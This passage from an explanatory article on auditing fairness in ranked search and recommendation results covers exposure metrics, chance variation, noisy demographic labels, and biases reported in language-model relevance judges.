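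This is reassuring about group measures, but the simulation was a favourable case because the simulated users didn't discriminate by group and the two groups in the artificial datasets had equal average relevance by design. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can recover relevance from noisy clicks, but not what happens when users' clicks reflect prejudice.

### Relevance judged by language models

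Companies increasingly use language models to grade relevance, as LinkedIn does, because human judgements are slow and expensive. Models often rank competing search systems in roughly the same order as human judges do. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes work at Microsoft's Bing in which a model matched searchers' own feedback much better than outside human raters did. These findings are a good reason to use models to compare search engines, but proportional exposure also requires accurate estimates of how much more relevant one result is than another.

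Models tend to grade search results as more relevant than people do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues had four small open models grade search results from 0 to 3. The models gave 45% to 67% of the passages a higher grade than human assessors did, and 5% to 12% a lower one. Their confidence was nearly as high when they were wrong as when they were right. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Portuguese-language search, every model gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any human annotator.

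If exposure must be proportional to relevance, adding the same amount to every relevance grade changes the share of exposure each group deserves. Suppose human assessors give two groups average grades of 2 and 1, so the more relevant group deserves twice as much exposure. If the assessors add half a point to every grade, the averages become 2.5 and 1.5, and the deserved ratio falls to 1.67. The order of the results stays the same, so an ordinary test of ranking quality might not detect the change.

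*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) finds that models and people disagree about relevance mostly on particular kinds of query. Yu and colleagues shortened passages while keeping their meaning, and all four models gave the shorter versions lower grades. If the same happens with résumés, a group whose members write shorter ones will appear less relevant.

The provider's identity can also affect relevance ratings. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed only the company name in real advertisements, for searches that didn't mention a company. GPT-4o rated 59.6% of job advertisements less than "good" when they carried the name of a large job platform, and 64.5% when they carried that of a smaller one. GPT-4o also rated Chinese translations of the advertisements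 more favourably than the English originals, while a smaller model trained for the task rated the translations much less favourably.

The same study, by researchers at Microsoft, found strong gender stereotypes. The smaller model gave an engineering recruitment advertisement a relevance score of 0.270 when the search was for jobs for "females" and 0.867 when it was for "males". A nursing advertisement scored 0.871 for "females" and 0.246 for "males". Wang and colleagues shifted the published figures by undisclosed constants to protect company data, and they chose which comparisons to report. Small changes of wording also had large effects. The engineering advertisement scored 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35". Because the gender is in the search, the direct harm is to job seekers looking at advertisements, but a model that links engineering with men is also a poor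 choice for scoring the relevance of a woman's engineering résumé.

Hiding people's demographics from the model may not solve this. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) finds that models' preferences for some kinds of content can lead to unequal outcomes between groups, and that disclosing demographics added only a small effect. Some of its groups are small (one has 17 people), so it gives stronger evidence that such inequality occurs than of which groups are disadvantaged.

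The risk of circularity is greatest when similar models do both the ranking and the judging. Balog and colleagues found that language-model judges significantly favoured rankers based on language models, and had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems. If both models undervalue the same candidates, exposure will closely follow the judged relevance, and a proportionality test will not detect the problem.

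Auditors can guard against biased relevance labels by reporting the exposure gap before and after adjusting for relevance. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* notes that measures that ignore relevance can help reveal unfairness in the relevance data. If most of the gap disappears after the adjustment, the groups may differ in relevance, or the labels may be biased. To tell which, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the ranking system, such as a new assessment by people who can't see the candidates' names, earlier positions or scores.

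## How exposure is measured over many rankings

A single list can rarely give people exposure in proportion to their relevance, because attention usually falls much faster down a list than relevance does. Under logarithmic weights, for example, the first of two equally good job candidates gets 61% of the attention and the second 39%, although each deserves half.

The mismatch is larger in long lists. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) ranked 1,728 Airbnb listings in Geneva by guests' review scores, which tend to be high for almost all listings. If attention should be proportional to those scores, the average listing deserves about 0.06% of it. The paper assumes geometric attention weights with a stopping probability of 0.5 and a cut-off after fifth place. First place then gets 52% of the attention, almost 900 times what the average listing deserves.

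A ranking system can come closer to proportional exposure by changing the order from one search to the next, either to make up for past shortfalls or at random. The auditor then has to combine many rankings into one score, and the method used can determine the result.

### Adding up exposure over a series of searches

Amortised exposure is exposure added up over a series of rankings. Biega and colleagues scale the attention and the relevance in each list so that each adds up to 1. They then total both for each person over the whole series. The series is fair if everyone's total attention is in the same proportion to their total relevance. The unfairness score is:

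unfairness = sum over all people *i* of |*A*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ|

Here *A*ᵢ is a person's total attention and *R*ᵢ their total relevance. After one search, the two equally good candidates have 0.61 and 0.39 of the attention and deserve 0.5 each, so the score is 0.23. If the next search reverses their order, each has a total attention of 1 and the score returns to zero. If the order stays the same, the score rises to 0.45.

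The formula doesn't divide by the number of searches, so a long series can score worse than a short one with the same bias. It also gives the same score whether ten people each fall 0.1 short or one person falls 1 short. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) lists undefined scores as another fault. For example, scaling the relevance in a list where nobody is relevant means dividing by zero.

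This measure is for individuals and gives only partial information about groups. A group's total shortfall is the sum of its members' shortfalls, so if every individual's shortfall is zero, every group's is too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system that always favoured the same half of the men and the same half of the women could have a very high unfairness score with no gap between men and women.

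Biega and colleagues also wrote a program that reorders each new list to reduce the unfairness accumulated so far, while keeping the quality of the ranking above a chosen limit. They tested it assuming that first place gets all the attention, as on Uber, which by default shows a customer only the top match. With 100 equally relevant people, the unfairness score fell to zero every 100 searches, when everyone had been first equally often. On the Airbnb data, without a quality limit, the score came close to zero about once every *n* searches, where *n* is the number of listings (1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong). A landlord in an unpopular city or with a short rental season might never get that many searches.

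Compensation can also conflict with ranking quality. When relevance fell exponentially down the list, the program could not reorder anyone without losing more than half of that quality. With any stricter limit on quality loss, it kept the original order, and the unfairness score rose with every search.

### Drawing the order at random

A randomised ranking policy assigns a probability to each possible order of candidates and draws one order for each search. A candidate's expected exposure is the average of their position weights over all the orders, weighted by each order's probability.

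One common way to build such a policy is the Plackett–Luce model, which Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) applied to film recommendations in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*. The model fills the ranking from the top, choosing each candidate from those remaining with probability proportional to exp(score / β). The temperature β controls how random the order is. Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.80 and 0.77. With β = 0.01, the better candidate comes first 95% of the time and gets 60% of the attention on average. With β = 0.1, they come first 57% of the time and get 52%, which is much closer to proportional.

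Someone who knows the ranking policy can calculate expected exposure directly, but an outside auditor has to repeat the search and average the results. If a coin toss decides the order of two candidates, each list gives one of them 61% of the exposure and the other 39%, so a single observation is 11 points from the true average of 50%. After 100 repetitions, the standard error is about 1 point. Repeating the search on different days is less reliable because the candidates change.

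Diaz and colleagues measure expected exposure separately for each information need, such as a search for a nurse, and object to adding up attention across different needs. They worry that a system might make up a shortfall in searches where the extra exposure doesn't help. For example, a qualified nurse who ranked too low in searches for nurses could get the missing exposure in searches for accountants, and an amortised total would count the shortfall as made up.

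### Averaging shares and averaging gaps

The same difficulty arises when an auditor compares groups. Suppose a system returns two lists of ten, each with five people from group A and five from group B. The first list ranks everyone from A above everyone from B, and the second does the reverse. Under logarithmic weights, B gets 35.1% of the attention in the first list and 64.9% in the second, against a reference share of 50%.

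| Calculation | Result for B | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two shares, then subtract 50% | 0 | No disparity |
| Subtract 50% from each share, then average the two gaps | 0 | No disparity |
| Ignore the signs of the gaps, then average them | 14.9 points | Large disparity |
| Divide B's attention by A's in each list, then average the ratios | 1.19 | B is ahead |

The first two calculations always agree when the reference is the same for every list. The result changes if the auditor drops the sign of each gap before averaging. Squared gaps and Kullback–Leibler divergences have the same effect, so an auditor who averages a divergence over many searches will report a disparity here, while one who pools the attention first will report none.

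The average squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. In this example the average gap is zero, so the average squared gap equals the variance. A system that put A first both times would have the same average squared gap, but its average gap would be 14.9 points and its variance zero. Reporting the average gap and the variance separately distinguishes the two systems.

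Unsigned gaps are also large when there is no bias. If a system shuffled these ten people at random, B's attention share would have a standard deviation of 7.6 points. An auditor who averages unsigned gaps therefore needs to compare the result with random shuffles of the same lists, not with zero. Signed gaps from random shuffles tend to cancel when averaged. Over 100 independent shuffles, the average signed gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it is much better for detecting a small, steady bias.

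The auditor also has to decide how much each search counts. If 900 employers saw the list with A first and 100 saw the one with B first, B's share averaged over employers would be 38%, a gap of 12 points. Averaging over the two searches would still give a gap of zero. Averaging over employers suits questions about total visibility, but it lets one popular query dominate the result, which averaging over searches prevents.

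### When gaps may cancel

It is reasonable to let exposure gaps cancel across lists when the lists are interchangeable. If 1,000 employers search for the same kind of worker and a coin toss decides which group comes first in each list, every list is unbalanced because one group has to come first, but both groups have the same chance of being seen by similar employers.

Letting exposure gaps cancel out across rankings is much harder to defend when the rankings are for different jobs. Suppose group A comes first in searches for software engineers and group B comes first in searches for receptionists. The gaps add up to zero, but B's members are prominent only in searches for the lower-paid job. The readers may differ too. If large companies always see A first and small ones always see B first, the two groups don't have the same opportunities, even if every company is hiring for the same role.

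One-off decisions are another problem, because low exposure in one ranking can only be made up for in a later one. If an employer fills a single vacancy from the first list, a good position in another employer's list doesn't give that job to the person who missed out on it, and the second list may contain different members of B. Timing can matter even when the same people reappear, since early popularity on many platforms brings more attention later.

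An auditor can average the signed gaps within each type of job, which reduces random variation, and then average the absolute values of those results across job types, so that opposite biases in different jobs don't cancel out. In the example of engineers and receptionists, this gives 14.9 points instead of zero. The method needs enough searches for each type of job, or the absolute values will again be mostly noise.

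### Attention that does harm

Adding up attention across searches also assumes that the people being ranked want all of it. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, give the example of a female doctor who is as relevant as her colleagues and gets a fair total of attention, but all of it from searches such as "rude" and "bad dentist". They call this fairwashing because the total makes the rankings look fairer than they are.

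Their correction multiplies the attention and the relevance in each search by the search's polarity, a number that is positive if a high place helps and negative if it harms. Suppose a woman and a man are equally good dentists and swap places between two searches, with the woman first for "bad dentist" and second for "good dentist". Without polarity, each has half the total attention. With a polarity of −1 for "bad dentist" and +1 for "good dentist", her total is 0.387 − 0.613, or −0.226, and his is +0.226. Both deserve zero, so the totals now show the disparity.

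Balagopalan and colleagues also object to comparing only totals or averages, even when all attention is welcome. They compare the distribution of a person's attention over the searches with the distribution of that person's relevance. One of their measures uses the Wasserstein distance, which here means sorting a person's attention values and relevance values from smallest to largest, pairing them up and averaging the absolute differences. A candidate who gets 0.613 in one search and 0.387 in another, but deserves 0.5 in both, has a total gap of zero and a Wasserstein distance of 0.113.

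Sorting the values discards information about which search each one came from. If a candidate deserves 0.6 of the attention for one job and 0.4 for another but gets the reverse, the sorted values match and the distance is zero. This version of the measure detects attention that is too uneven, but can miss cases where a candidate gets attention in the wrong search.

Balagopalan and colleagues score unfairness as the distance between attention and relevance for the worst-treated individual, whereas Biega and colleagues add up the gaps of all individuals. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, for a suitable class of distances, no group's unfairness can exceed that of the worst-treated individual. They average attention and relevance over a group's members, so individual gaps can cancel out but can't grow.

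These ideas were tested on four datasets, with logarithmic weights for the first ten places and zero for the rest. The two artificial datasets imitate the example of the doctor. In them, women get attention in four of eight rankings, and all four are negative. The two real datasets contain 6,197 profiles from RateMDs, a site where patients review doctors, and about 13,500 Wikipedia articles. Taking polarity into account changed every fairness measure, and fairwashing appeared especially in the group measures. The RateMDs result is not evidence of bias on that site, because a language model scored how well each doctor's reviews matched each of 60 searches, and it scored doctors from every specialty, even for "best dentist".

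Another test used anonymised data from Xing, a professional network, with 57 job searches and 2,236 candidates. Balagopalan and colleagues assumed men and women were equally relevant. They gave four searches for software jobs a polarity of 1 and the other 53 a polarity of 0, as if a recruiter were hiring only software engineers. Polarity here represents how much a search matters, because ranking high harms nobody.

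| Group measure | Change in unfairness when only software searches count |
|---|---|
| Difference between average attention and average relevance | +16% |
| The same, with the difference in spread added | +40% |
| Wasserstein distance | −90% |
| Difference in exposure per unit of relevance | about +1,500% |

The first measure adds up the gaps before taking their size, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The 16% rise therefore suggests that gaps in the other 53 searches had partly cancelled those in the software searches. The Wasserstein distance probably fell because 53 of the 57 searches now contribute nothing to an average over all 57. Balagopalan and colleagues measured only groups in this test because the data have no identifiers to link a person's appearances. They therefore treated every candidate as appearing once, and a candidate who appears only once cannot make up a shortfall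 later.

Measuring unfairness to the worst-treated person instead of summing it over everyone can also change which remedy looks better. On the RateMDs data, re-ranking for the worst-treated doctor reduced unfairness to that doctor by 70%, while the method of Biega and colleagues reduced it by 28%. Summed over all doctors, unfairness fell by 5.7% with the method of Biega and colleagues and rose by 0.4% with re-ranking for the worst-treated doctor.

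### Pooling exposure over users

In a recommender system, each user gets a personal list, often without typing a query. Researchers who measure fairness to sellers or artists commonly add up an item's exposure over all users, which can conceal segregation. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a job site has two male users, two female users and four jobs. All four jobs suit every user, but two pay well and two pay badly. The site shows one job at a time, so a fair system would show each job to each user a quarter of the time.

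Suppose the site shows the men only the two well-paid jobs and the women only the two badly paid ones, each half of the time. Across all four users, every job gets a quarter of the exposure, so no employer loses out, but the women never see a well-paid job.

Wu and colleagues define six measures. Each takes users individually, by group or all together, and items individually or by group. It averages the difference between actual and target exposure within those sets, then squares the average. In the example, men's exposure to each well-paid job is 0.25 above target, and women's is 0.25 below. Averaging over all users gives zero, which is still zero when squared. Averaging over men and women separately gives 0.25 and −0.25, which both square to 0.0625.

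A system that gives every user the target exposure to every item scores zero on all six measures. But a zero on a measure that pools all users doesn't show whether men and women each receive the target exposure.

The effect of pooling depends on the data. Wu and colleagues compared 105 versions of film recommenders, with users grouped by gender or age and films by genre. The measure for individual users and films agreed only weakly with the other five about which systems were fairer. The measure for groups of users agreed strongly with the one that pools all users, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the small number of groups. Pooling over gender would therefore rarely have changed the comparison between these systems. Segregation is more likely in job recommendations than in film recommendations, because men and women have historically done different work.

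### Inequality between groups and within them

To separate inequality between groups from inequality within them, *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* borrows a measure of income inequality from economics. It adds up each item's exposure over all users' lists, averages over the items of each provider (a seller, publisher or brewery, for example) and calculates the generalised entropy index:

GEI(α) = 1 / (*M*α(α − 1)) × sum over all providers *j* of [(*e*ⱼ / *ē*)^α − 1]

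*M* is the number of providers, *e*ⱼ is the exposure of provider *j*, and *ē* is the average exposure. The index is zero when all providers have the same exposure. It is more sensitive to providers with very little exposure when α is low, and to providers with a great deal when α is high. At α = 2, the index is half the variance divided by the square of the mean. The formula would divide by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so logarithmic versions replace it there.

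The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every provider had its group's average exposure, and the within-group part is the rest. Singh and Joachims' example of six job applicants illustrates this, with α = 2 and logarithmic weights.

| Order | Total | Between men and women | Within each gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men, then three women | 0.080 | 0.042 (53%) | 0.038 (47%) |
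| One woman, three men, two women | 0.080 | 0.002 (2%) | 0.078 (98%) |
| Everyone in every place equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a single list, every order of the same people gives the same total inequality, because the places and their weights don't change. The second order almost removes the gap between men and women, but only by moving the inequality into the groups. Changing people's places over many rankings is the only way to reduce the total.

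The paper tested the index on recommendations of video games, beers and games from the Steam platform, using eight methods for making exposure fairer. It grouped providers by number of items or by popularity, not by demographics. On the Steam data, differences between groups usually explained much more of the inequality when providers were grouped by popularity than by number of items. When differences between groups explain little of the inequality, the reason may therefore be only that the auditor chose an uninformative grouping.

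The choice of α changed which method performed best. In one test on the beer data, FairRec had the lowest inequality at α = 0 (0.89, against 1.22 for ElasticRank), while ElasticRank had the lowest at α = 2 (1.56, against 1.95 for FairRec). FairRec did more to help breweries that hardly anyone saw, and ElasticRank did more to limit the exposure of the leading ones. The same reversal appeared in all five repeated runs on the Steam data.

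The index uses total exposure across all users, so it cannot detect a provider that the system recommends only to women or only to men. The score also depends on how the researchers define a provider. They merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one, which in the beer data combined 614 breweries and removed any inequality among them from the score.

At α = 0, the index is infinite if any provider has no exposure, so the usual solution is to add a tiny amount to every provider's exposure. In one run on the Steam data, the unmodified recommender gave no exposure to 23 of the 42 publishers. Raising the added amount from a trillionth to a millionth of the average exposure cut the recommender's score from 15.4 to 7.9. The same change also reversed the order of two fairness methods, FOCF and PMMF, although their recommendations had not changed.

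## How far the score depends on the choices behind it

Two auditors can measure the same ranking and get different scores without either making a mistake. They may make different assumptions about how readers behave, cut off the list at different ranks, label people differently or compare the groups with different formulas. Chance also affects the score, because even a random shuffle rarely gives two groups equal attention. Some of these influences change only the size of a disparity, while others can reverse its direction.

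### Searching for a reader who would make the list fair

Outside auditors seldom know how people read the list they are auditing. Sapiezynski and colleagues responded with the Viable-Λ test, where Λ (capital lambda) stands for the settings of the weighting model. The auditor chooses a shape for the weights, a reference share, a way to measure the distance between a group's attention share and that reference, and the largest distance that still counts as fair. A program then tries every plausible setting to find those that keep the group within that distance. With geometric weights, the only setting is the stopping probability.

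If a group's attention share is too far from the reference at every setting, the list fails. If it is close enough at only some settings, the auditor has to check whether real readers behave as those settings assume. For example, a list might pass only if recruiters read at least 30 résumés on average, so the auditor would need to find out whether they do.

The result depends heavily on the range of settings the auditor allows. If the reference is the group's share of the list, every list passes under a nearly flat attention curve, so a list can fail only if the auditor rules out such curves. In an example from Sapiezynski and colleagues, an auditor who is sure that people view between 2 and 50 of 100 profiles on average can limit the stopping probability to between 0.02 and 0.5.

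They tried the test on three services in 2019 and stressed that they were demonstrating a method, not accusing anyone of bias. The first was a résumé search engine that Chen and colleagues had earlier searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. Those searches produced 692 lists, and 412 of them had at least 100 candidates. When the largest acceptable gap was one standard error, about 92% of the 412 passed. Around 6% were unfair to women for every reader the program tried, and 3% were unfair to men. When the largest acceptable gap was two standard errors, every list passed.

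The 92% pass rate is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because the program looked for the most favourable reader separately for each list. One list could pass with recruiters who read ten résumés and the next with recruiters who read 50, although the same sort of recruiter probably used both. The results at fixed reading depths are more informative. The researchers tested nine depths, from 10% to 50% of the list, and at every depth more lists under-represented women than men. If order had nothing to do with gender, the two counts should have been about equal. The test ignores relevance, though, so it can't show whether differences in experience explain the pattern.

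The second service was the dating site where the researchers ran one search 672 times. White users held first place in 54% of the lists but made up 48% of the profiles shown. For readers who look at only a few profiles, more lists were therefore unfair to Black users than to everyone else. For readers who look at 30% to 45% of the list, more lists favoured Black users, who often held other high places. Combining several lists made a fair result more likely, but more lists had to be combined when the weights were steep.

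The third study measured political slant in Google results. It scored each website from −1 to 1, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its pages on Twitter, and averaged the scores using the position weights. The results for "obamacare continue" included three strongly conservative sites, but three of the first four results leaned liberal. The page therefore leaned conservative as a whole but liberal at the top. For "medicare reform", a strongly conservative site came first and almost everything below it was liberal, so the slant reversed in the other direction. The researchers picked these queries out of 1,443 to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often such reversals happen.

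The limits of the attention curve also limit the test. A single stopping probability can't describe the effects of page breaks, such as people clicking the last result on a page more often than the one before it. Readers also behave differently when a company changes its ranking, so Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that a company would have to reorder its results, measure attention again and repeat.

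Other metrics depend on the weights too. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) varied the settings of several metrics on book recommendations and academic search. Almost all were sensitive to the stopping probability, and the logarithm of Singh and Joachims' disparate impact ratio was extremely sensitive.

### Long lists and small groups

A score of 0.9 might mean a mild disparity in a list of 20 but a much worse one in a list of 500. Schumacher and colleagues examined this when they compared eleven metrics. Three are Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures. Six compare the groups' mean exposure, disparate treatment or disparate impact, each as a difference and as a ratio. The other two are attention-weighted rank fairness, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and pairwise parity. The table lists the thirteen properties they looked for in the metrics.

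| Property | Metrics that have it |
|---|---|
| Shows which group is behind | Six exposure measures, pairwise parity |
| Has fixed upper and lower limits | Prefix measures, attention-weighted rank fairness, difference in mean exposure, pairwise parity |
| Rises when a protected person swaps places with a higher-ranked, no more relevant person from the other group | Six exposure measures, pairwise parity |
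| Changes more for a swap near the top than for one lower down | Six exposure measures |
| Takes account of whether the more relevant members of a group rank above the less relevant | Two disparate impact measures |
| Stays the same if relevance scores are shifted or rescaled | None |
| Gives random orders a fair score on average | Three exposure differences, pairwise parity |
| Has the same extreme scores at every list length | Pairwise parity |
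| Has the same extreme scores whatever the group sizes | Pairwise parity |
| Has equally bad extremes for both groups | Pairwise parity |
| In short lists, prefers one protected person at the top to many at the bottom | Six exposure measures |
| In long lists, prefers many at the bottom to one at the top | Six exposure measures |
| Falls when someone from the other group joins the end of the list | Six exposure measures |

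Pairwise parity doesn't apply to the last three properties, which concern systems that rank only part of the pool. The two properties about relevance apply only to the four metrics that use it.

A measure can lack one of the properties without being flawed. Attention-weighted rank fairness doesn't always rise when a protected person moves up, but a measure of balance should fall in that case if the protected group already has too much attention. Some of the properties make sense only for a score that measures how well the protected group is doing, rather than how balanced attention is.

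The results for list length and group size are more troubling. Schumacher and colleagues made artificial lists of 20 to 500 equally relevant people, 30% of them from the protected group, and put that group either entirely first or entirely last. They then fixed the length at 100 and varied the protected group's share from 10% to 90%. The extreme scores of every metric they plotted changed with length, group share, or both. They didn't plot pairwise parity, but proved that its extreme scores never change.

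The attention share also depends on the length of the list. Take a list with equal numbers from groups A and B and everyone from A ranked first. Under logarithmic weights, B gets 35.1% of the attention in a list of ten, 38.4% in a list of 100 and 41.6% in a list of 500. The order is the worst possible for B every time, yet B's gap from 50% falls from 14.9 points to 8.4. With geometric weights and a stopping probability of 0.3, the gap grows, because B's share drops from 14.4% in a list of ten to almost zero in a list of 100. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the logarithm causes much of the inconsistency in the metrics they tested.

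Small groups suffer most from this. If ten people in a list of 100 belong to group B and hold the last ten places, they get 7.2% of the attention under logarithmic weights, only 2.8 points below their 10% share of the list. Attention-weighted rank fairness gives this list 0.998 out of 1. If the same ten people hold the first ten places, they get 21.7% of the attention and the score is 0.98. Judged by score alone, the list with the minority at the bottom is fairer. Schumacher and colleagues warn that metrics like these can fail to reveal discrimination against minorities, who may be the most likely to face it.

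Ratios are unstable when one group has little exposure, and they can grow without limit as lists get longer. Suppose a pool has equal numbers from groups A and B, and a system puts one person from A in last place and people from B in all the other places. As the list gets longer, B's total exposure grows while the weight of the last place shrinks towards zero. Under logarithmic weights, B's mean exposure is 15 times A's in a list of ten, 138 times in a list of 100 and 632 times in a list of 500. If the auditor divides A's exposure by B's instead, the same lists give ratios of 0.07, 0.007 and 0.002. An average over many searches could therefore depend almost entirely on a few extreme lists. Raj and Ekstrand avoided this by taking logarithms of the ratios and smoothing them.

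In Raj and Ekstrand's book data, the ratios and the score based on the FA*IR test changed with list length, but in their academic search data length had no effect. An auditor can't assume that a metric that was stable on one service will be stable on another.

Metrics that use relevance have another weakness. Adding the same amount to every relevance score changes how much exposure each group appears to deserve. Schumacher and colleagues did this for five topics from a Wikipedia ranking contest. For two of them, the metric scores fell from above the fair value to below it, so the protected group went from appearing favored to appearing disadvantaged, although the order of the articles was the same.

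### How much of a gap chance could produce

A gap in attention is evidence of a biased order only if it is larger than random ordering would usually produce. The natural comparison keeps the same people in the list and shuffles them. If *n* is the number of places, *p* the group's share of them and *w*ᵢ the normalised weight of place *i*, the variance of the group's attention share over all possible shuffles is:

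variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × *n*/(*n* − 1) × sum over all places of (*w*ᵢ − 1/*n*)²

In a random shuffle, each place has a probability *p* of holding a member of the group, which gives the term *p*(1 − *p*). The places aren't independent, because putting a member in one place leaves fewer for the others. The factor *n*/(*n* − 1) accounts for this. The last term measures how uneven the weights are. It is zero if every place has the same weight, because order then makes no difference.

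For a list of ten with equal groups and logarithmic weights, the squared deviations add up to 0.0209. Multiplying by 10/9 and by 0.25 gives a variance of 0.0058, so the standard deviation is 7.6 points. When all of A comes first, B's gap of 14.9 points is about two standard deviations.

Under a normal distribution, a shortfall at least that large would happen 2.5% of the time. The true figure is 0.4%, because only one of the 252 possible arrangements of the two groups, the one with all of A first, gives B so little attention. An auditor should count arrangements instead of relying on a standard deviation for short lists and for small groups in longer lists. A group of ten that fills the bottom of a list of 100 is only 1.8 standard deviations below its expected attention, although a random shuffle would put all ten there about once in 17 trillion attempts.

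The Viable-Λ test instead uses the binomial standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For ten places and equal groups this is 15.8 percentage points, so the list with all of A first passes, as did the list of six job applicants with all the men on top. The formula describes how much the composition of a random sample varies, and it doesn't include the order of the members or the position weights.

The table compares the two yardsticks for lists with equal groups, in percentage points.

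| Places in the list | Random shuffle, logarithmic weights | Random shuffle, geometric weights (0.3) | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 20.9 | 2.2 |

With logarithmic weights, the binomial standard error is about twice as large as it should be, so the test misses real disparities. With steep geometric weights and a long list, the binomial standard error is far too small. For example, with 100 places and a stopping probability of 0.3, most random shuffles would produce a gap of more than one binomial standard error and would look unfair to a reader who used that threshold.

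For a list of 100 résumés, the reading depths that Sapiezynski and colleagues tried correspond to stopping probabilities from about 0.1 down to 0.02. With equal groups, the standard deviation from shuffling the list falls from 10.4 to 2.8 points over that range, while the binomial error stays at 5. The same threshold was therefore too strict for recruiters who read little and too lenient for those who read a lot.

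When the weights are steep, a few people at the top of each list determine the result, so longer lists don't reduce chance variation. Only more lists can reduce it, and they have to be reasonably independent. Ten searches that return the same three people at the top provide little more information than one.

A shuffle test shows only whether order is related to group, so its result can't prove that a ranking is fair or that it discriminates. Any relation may come from bias, from real differences in relevance, or from both.

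### Missing and mistaken labels

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows everyone's group. Suppose instead that a tool guesses gender from names, correctly identifies 90% of women and mistakes 10% of men for women. If its errors are unrelated to rank, the women's measured attention share is 0.9 times their true share plus 0.1 times the men's. When women hold the bottom half of a list of ten, their true share is 35.1% and their measured share is 38.1%. The gap between their attention share and their 50% share of the list therefore shrinks by a fifth, from 14.9 points to 11.9. If the tool guessed at random, the measured gap would be zero on average.

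An auditor who knows the tool's error rates can reverse this calculation by subtracting 0.1 from the measured share and dividing by 0.8 (the difference between the two rates). Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, show that under certain assumptions about how errors arise, the true exposure gap is a linear function of the measured one. The correction magnifies chance variation, so it works poorly when the labels are inaccurate.

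Labelling errors can also create a false gap. If a minority makes up 10% of the people in a list and receives exactly 10% of the attention, a tool that recognises 60% of its members and wrongly adds 2% of everyone else will measure its attention share as 7.8%. Compared with a 10% reference from official statistics, the minority appears to be 2.2 points behind. The gap disappears if the auditor calculates the reference from the same tool's labels.

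None of this helps if the errors depend on rank. In an example from Ghazimatin and colleagues, a recruiting tool ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair. The labelling program correctly labels Bob a man and Alicia a woman, but it labels Charles a woman and Clair a man. The labelled order is man, woman, woman, man, so pairwise parity is zero and the list looks fair, although both women actually rank below both men. Under logarithmic weights, the women's attention share appears to be 44% instead of 36%.

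Ghazimatin and colleagues also prove that guessed labels alone can't show whether a system is fair, however many rankings the auditor collects. Suppose two systems give people the same scores, between 0 and 2. In the first, scores are unrelated to group, but the labelling tool puts anyone who scores 1 or more in group B and everyone else in group A. In the second, the tool labels everyone correctly, and everyone in B scores at least 1 while everyone in A scores less. The auditor sees the same scores and labels from both, although the first system is perfectly fair and the second is as unfair as possible. To tell them apart, the auditor needs some outside knowledge of the tool's errors, such as a sample of people who have stated their own group.

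*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested five tools that infer race or gender, four from names and one from photographs of faces. It used North Carolina voter records to test the name tools and a public collection of photographs to test the face tool. The tools tended to misclassify members of minorities as White, and the face tool tended to misclassify women as men.

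They then gave the guessed labels to a re-ranking algorithm from LinkedIn that tries to match each group's share of the top places to its share of the population. In simulations, the less accurate the labels were, the more unequal the groups' average attention became. With poor enough labels, some re-ranked lists were less fair than the original lists.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson also used three real rankings, of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 company founders and 1,115 showjumpers and other riders. For the chess players, re-ranking with labels from one pair of name-based tools made the list less fair than the original. Among the founders, the five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were all White or Asian, so the algorithm promoted the wrong people and the actual Hispanic men received little attention.

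The researchers could see this because they scored the results with better labels than the algorithm had. An auditor who used the company's own tool would find that the groups' shares matched their targets almost perfectly. Independent labels are therefore more useful than a larger sample labeled with the company's tool. Even the researchers' labels for race were only perceptions. Three paid workers judged each photograph, and the researchers dropped between 2% and 6% of the people in each ranking because no two workers agreed.

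Accurate labels usually cost money, so an auditor may have to label only a sample. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) concentrate their labelling near the top of the list, where mistakes affect an exposure score most. They correct for this uneven sampling with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each labelled person's contribution by the probability of choosing that person, so someone with a one-in-five chance of being sampled counts five times.

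This estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many samples, whichever places the auditor favours. A poor choice of places only makes each estimate less precise. The labels can also be reused, because a person's group doesn't change from one search to the next. However, the method assumes that the labels people provide are correct, so it solves the problem of labelling costs but doesn't correct wrong labels.

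Some metrics handle missing labels worse than others. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* reports that Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures treat any list with fewer than ten labelled people as perfectly fair. Raj and Ekstrand had so much trouble with missing data and special cases in these measures that they left them out of that comparison.

### Do different metrics agree?

In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner found conditions under which six metrics rank systems in nearly the same order, so an auditor's choice among them hardly matters. The metrics were Yang and Stoyanovich's three, skew, a comparison of exposure and a pairwise comparison. They described a ranking process by a single number for the protected group's advantage, from total disadvantage to total advantage. When that number is above or below its neutral value, the group's chance of holding a place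 rises or falls steadily down the list.

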